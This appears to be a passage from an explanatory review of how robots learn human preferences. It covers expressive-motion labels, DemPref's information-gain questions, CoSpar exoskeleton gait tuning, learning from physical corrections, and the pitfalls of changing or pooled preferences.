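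If a robot learns a separate cost function for each emotion, people have to give a new set of answers for each one. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion*, instead have people label movements on three scales: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how energetic it is) and dominance (how much in control the robot seems). Every label then helps the robot learn about every emotion, and the robot can aim for emotions that nobody labelled. According to *ExpressMM* (2026), this was more efficient than learning separate cost functions in experiments with a simulated vacuum robot and the two-legged Cassie. The same paper describes a newer approach that prompts a language model to turn a written description of an expressive behaviour into robot movements.

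Viewers don't always agree on what a movement expresses, even when a person performs it. *PAMoR* (2026) cites a database of acted human movement in which observers identified the intended emotion 44 per cent of the time, from 12 per cent for shame to 87 per cent for sadness. In its own study of movements generated for a humanoid robot, viewers' accuracy ranged from 21 per cent for relaxed to 49 per cent for excited. Guessing among the eight emotions would give 12.5 per cent.

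### Choosing which question to ask

The answer to a two-option question gives at most one bit of information, so a robot that asks few questions has to choose them well. DemPref, a method by Bıyık and colleagues, starts with demonstrations, which give a rough estimate of the whole reward, and then refines that estimate with comparisons. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible set of weights, first from the demonstrations and then after each answer.

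They prove that, if demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational, collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. A demonstration is equally informative at either point, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one.

An older rule for choosing questions, called volume removal, looks for a pair of movements for which the robot thinks either answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same movement twice is one of the best possible questions by this rule, although the answer would reveal nothing. They replace the rule with information gain:

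information gain = the robot's uncertainty about her answer − the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her weights.

The second term is large when even someone who knew her tastes couldn't predict her answer, which usually means she would find the question hard. In the three-gait example, suppose the weights on speed and smoothness are (4, 2), (3, 3) or (2, 4), all equally plausible.

| Question | Chance of choosing the first gait under (4, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4) | Information gain |
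|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 80, 50 and 20 per cent | 0.19 bits |
| B or C? | 83, 71 and 55 per cent | 0.05 bits |
| A or A? | 50, 50 and 50 per cent | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the first and last questions the same high score, because the two possible answers to each are equally likely. Information gain is highest for the first. A designer can subtract a penalty from each question's score, for example for the time it takes to answer. The robot then stops asking when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, it would ask about A and C but not about B and C.

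In simulations, ten comparisons after one demonstration gave as good an estimate as 20 to 35 comparisons with no demonstration, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. In a simulated robot-arm task where good demonstrations were harder to provide, learning was slower after three demonstrations than after one.

The researchers also ran two studies with real users. In the first, 15 people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each tried both Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred to use that method again. With demonstrations alone, the robot had often learned to put so much weight on avoiding the block that it didn't reach for the goal.

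Participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, however. Several complained about the wait for each question, which took about 45 seconds to generate. The comparison also favoured DemPref in one respect, because people had to give their demonstrations through a keyboard and many struggled with it. The researchers had told everyone what the robot should do, so the study shows that people can convey a given goal this way, but it doesn't test whether the method can discover their own tastes.

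The second study compared the two rules for choosing questions, with 15 people using simulations and 12 using the real arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in every task, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said the movement learned from those questions matched their preferences better.

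### Asking the wearer of an exoskeleton

A person wearing a robot judges its movement partly by how it affects her own body. If long steps hurt her knee, the exoskeleton should take this into account, whereas a robot walking beside her could ignore it. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues asked wearers directly about their comfort. Their algorithm, CoSpar, chooses among gaits computed in advance for Atalante, an exoskeleton that can walk without crutches.

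CoSpar keeps an estimate of how much the wearer would like each gait, along with how uncertain the estimate is. Similar gaits get similar estimates. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws one plausible set of values at random from its current beliefs and selects the gait that scores best under them. It therefore sometimes tries gaits it is unsure about, but seldom those it already has good reason to think she dislikes.
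2. The wearer walks in this gait until she has formed an opinion.
3. She says whether she liked it more or less than the previous one, and may also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step.
4. CoSpar treats her suggestion as a further comparison, in which the suggested gait beat the one she had just tried, and updates its estimates.

The choice model assumes that the person senses each gait's value with a normally distributed error. The resulting curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve.

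In the main experiment, three people without disabilities each completed 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After five trials, CoSpar had narrowed the preferred step length to a fairly small range. To check the results, the researchers had each person walk with the step lengths that CoSpar rated highest, average and lowest, in random order and without being told which was which. All three people ranked them as CoSpar had predicted. A random ranking would match the prediction one time in six, so all three would match by chance about once in 216 attempts.

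One of the three participants repeated the experiment with two features at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width. This person preferred long, quick steps of medium width, and the blind rankings again agreed with the estimates. The results are encouraging, but distinguishing the best gait from the worst is much easier than finding the best among several good ones. The study also didn't include anyone who needs an exoskeleton to walk.

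Tucker and colleagues used masks to measure how much energy the participants used, and found no correlation between energy use and preference. With three people, they could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a wearer prefers the gait that takes the least effort, even though people often save energy when they walk unaided.

### Learning why a wearer prefers a gait

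CoSpar can find a comfortable step length without learning why the wearer likes it. If she switched to an exoskeleton with different motors, a 15-centimetre step might feel different, and she would probably have to answer the questions again. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) try to avoid this by learning a reward for what happens to the wearer, such as how much energy she uses, instead of for the machine's settings.

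The method simultaneously learns a forward model, which predicts how each setting will affect a particular person, and an inverse model, which infers from her comparisons how much she values each effect. In every round, she tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one while sensors measure the effects. After the last round, the computer looks for the setting whose predicted effects have the highest learned reward, without running any more trials.

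The two models affect which questions are useful. A comparison between low effort and high speed might reveal much about her preferences, but the robot can offer it only if it has found settings that produce those effects. The method therefore estimates, for each candidate setting, what the robot might observe, how both models would change, and how much uncertainty about close choices would fall.

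Park and Collins have tested the method only in simulation. They created 30 artificial users, each with eight measurable effects, and counted how many comparisons the inverse model needed to predict 90 per cent of their choices correctly. Random settings needed 958 comparisons, a method based on information gain needed 563, and the new method needed 413. At two minutes per comparison, the new method would save 18 hours compared with random settings but would still take nearly 14. It needed only about 50 comparisons, or less than two hours, to reach the same accuracy on pairs that differed more clearly.

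They also tested whether the learned reward remained useful after the machine changed. They restricted four of its eight settings in 210 ways and computed the best remaining combination each time. The new method came closer to the true optimum than the alternatives did. This is a useful test of transfer to new limits on the same machine, but not of transfer to a different machine.

Failing to measure an effect that the simulated users cared about greatly increased the method's error, while measuring irrelevant ones did much less harm. If a real wearer cares about pressure on her shins and nobody measures it, the method might attribute her preference to another effect that changes with the pressure.

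### Correcting the robot by hand

A person can also push the robot when she dislikes what it is doing. Many robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their original path as soon as she lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it as evidence about the reward she wants the robot to use. A simple way to update the weights is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected movement − features of the robot's movement),

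where α controls how far a single correction can change them. This is the same kind of subtraction as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but the correction starts from the robot's own movement.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup 0.5 metres above a table and 0.2 metres from a laptop. A person pushes the cup down to 0.3 metres above the table, and the push also moves it to 0.3 metres from the laptop. With α = 1, the weight on height falls by 0.2 and the weight on distance from the laptop rises by 0.1. If the person cared only about height, the change to the distance weight is a mistake. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning and propose ways to reduce it. They report that learning from physical corrections improved the robot's performance and people's satisfaction.

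People may also need to push the robot several times to get the motion they want. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) infers the weights from the sequence of corrections. Considering the corrections together could help the robot recognise that a second push only undid a side effect of the first.

In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023), the person demonstrates a complete corrected movement instead of giving the robot a push. The motors hold the arm up, so she can guide it by hand from start to finish. She doesn't have to position every joint correctly, because the robot computes the joint positions from the path of its gripper. The researchers then update the weights with the rule above.

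Their method learns one reward for the path and another for the speed. The path features are height above the table, distance from an obstacle and which side of the obstacle the arm passes. The speed reward can differ near the obstacle and far from it. The robot first plans the best path and then the best timing along it. When it planned both together, a reward for high speed made the path longer, and a reward for being in a certain place made the arm linger there to collect more reward.

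Separating the two also makes teaching easier, because a person can show the path without having to move at the right speed. The drawback is that the planner can't account for the speeds and accelerations of individual joints.

At Delft University of Technology, 14 people taught the arm to move tomatoes past an obstacle. In the first experiment, they chose their own preferences, whereas in the main earlier studies the researchers had told people what to teach. Most wanted a constant, medium speed, but at least one wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up. When the start, goal or obstacle then moved, most participants were satisfied without correcting the arm again. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding the robot and reported little mental or physical effort.

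In the second experiment, the researchers gave all participants the same three path preferences, such as staying far from the obstacle. Participants rated the learned path above two alternatives that each satisfied only two of the three. The learned paths were also closer to the participants' demonstrations, with average normalised errors of 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.23 to 0.39 for the alternatives.

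These results fit the idea that people can show their preferences more directly by moving the robot than by moving their own bodies, although the first experiment did not test a competing method. Avaei and colleagues also found that a strong preference for staying near an object could lead to a path that briefly collided with it. Giving more weight to avoiding collisions helped, but too much weight interfered with the person's preferences.

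### When answers change or come from someone else

Answering many questions is tiring, especially when each one requires a walk. Tucker and colleagues had people compare only two gaits at a time because remembering more was difficult. Tired people may also answer less carefully, which makes each additional question less informative.

Preferences can also change during the process. Someone new to an exoskeleton may like short steps until she trusts it, and then want longer ones. Suppose she chooses A over C ten times on Monday and C over A ten times on Friday. If the model assumes a fixed reward, its best estimate is that she is indifferent, although she had a clear preference on both days. Bıyık and colleagues say their method can be combined with earlier work on rewards that change over time. Park and Collins allow for changes in how the wearer's body responds to the machine, but keep her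 reward fixed. A designer could repeat a few early questions later and check whether the answers differ more often than ordinary errors would explain.

Pooling answers from several people can create the same false indifference. If half of them strongly prefer gait A and the other half strongly prefer gait C, the fitted reward is the same for both. Pooling is less of a problem when people are asked which movement looks sadder, because their ideas of sadness overlap. An expert's labels can then produce movements that strangers recognise, as Zhou and Dragan found. Pooling is riskier when people are asked which movement they would like to live with.

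In rehabilitation, researchers may deliberately choose someone other than the wearer to judge the movement. In *Using Human Ratings for Feedback Control*, Menner, Neuner and colleagues (2020) used therapists' ratings to train a reward for the Lokomat, a robot that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill. They collected measurements from 16 people without disabilities, who stayed passive while the robot walked them with good and bad settings. In tests with ten people without disabilities, a few adjustments based on the learned reward improved poor gaits.

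Menner and colleagues chose this approach partly because learning by trial and error usually takes a few hundred ratings, which is too many to collect during a patient's treatment. The therapists' ratings describe a healthy gait, which may not be the most comfortable one. A healthy gait may be the right goal for treatment, but if the patient later wears an exoskeleton to get around her house, its designer would have more reason to use her own feedback.
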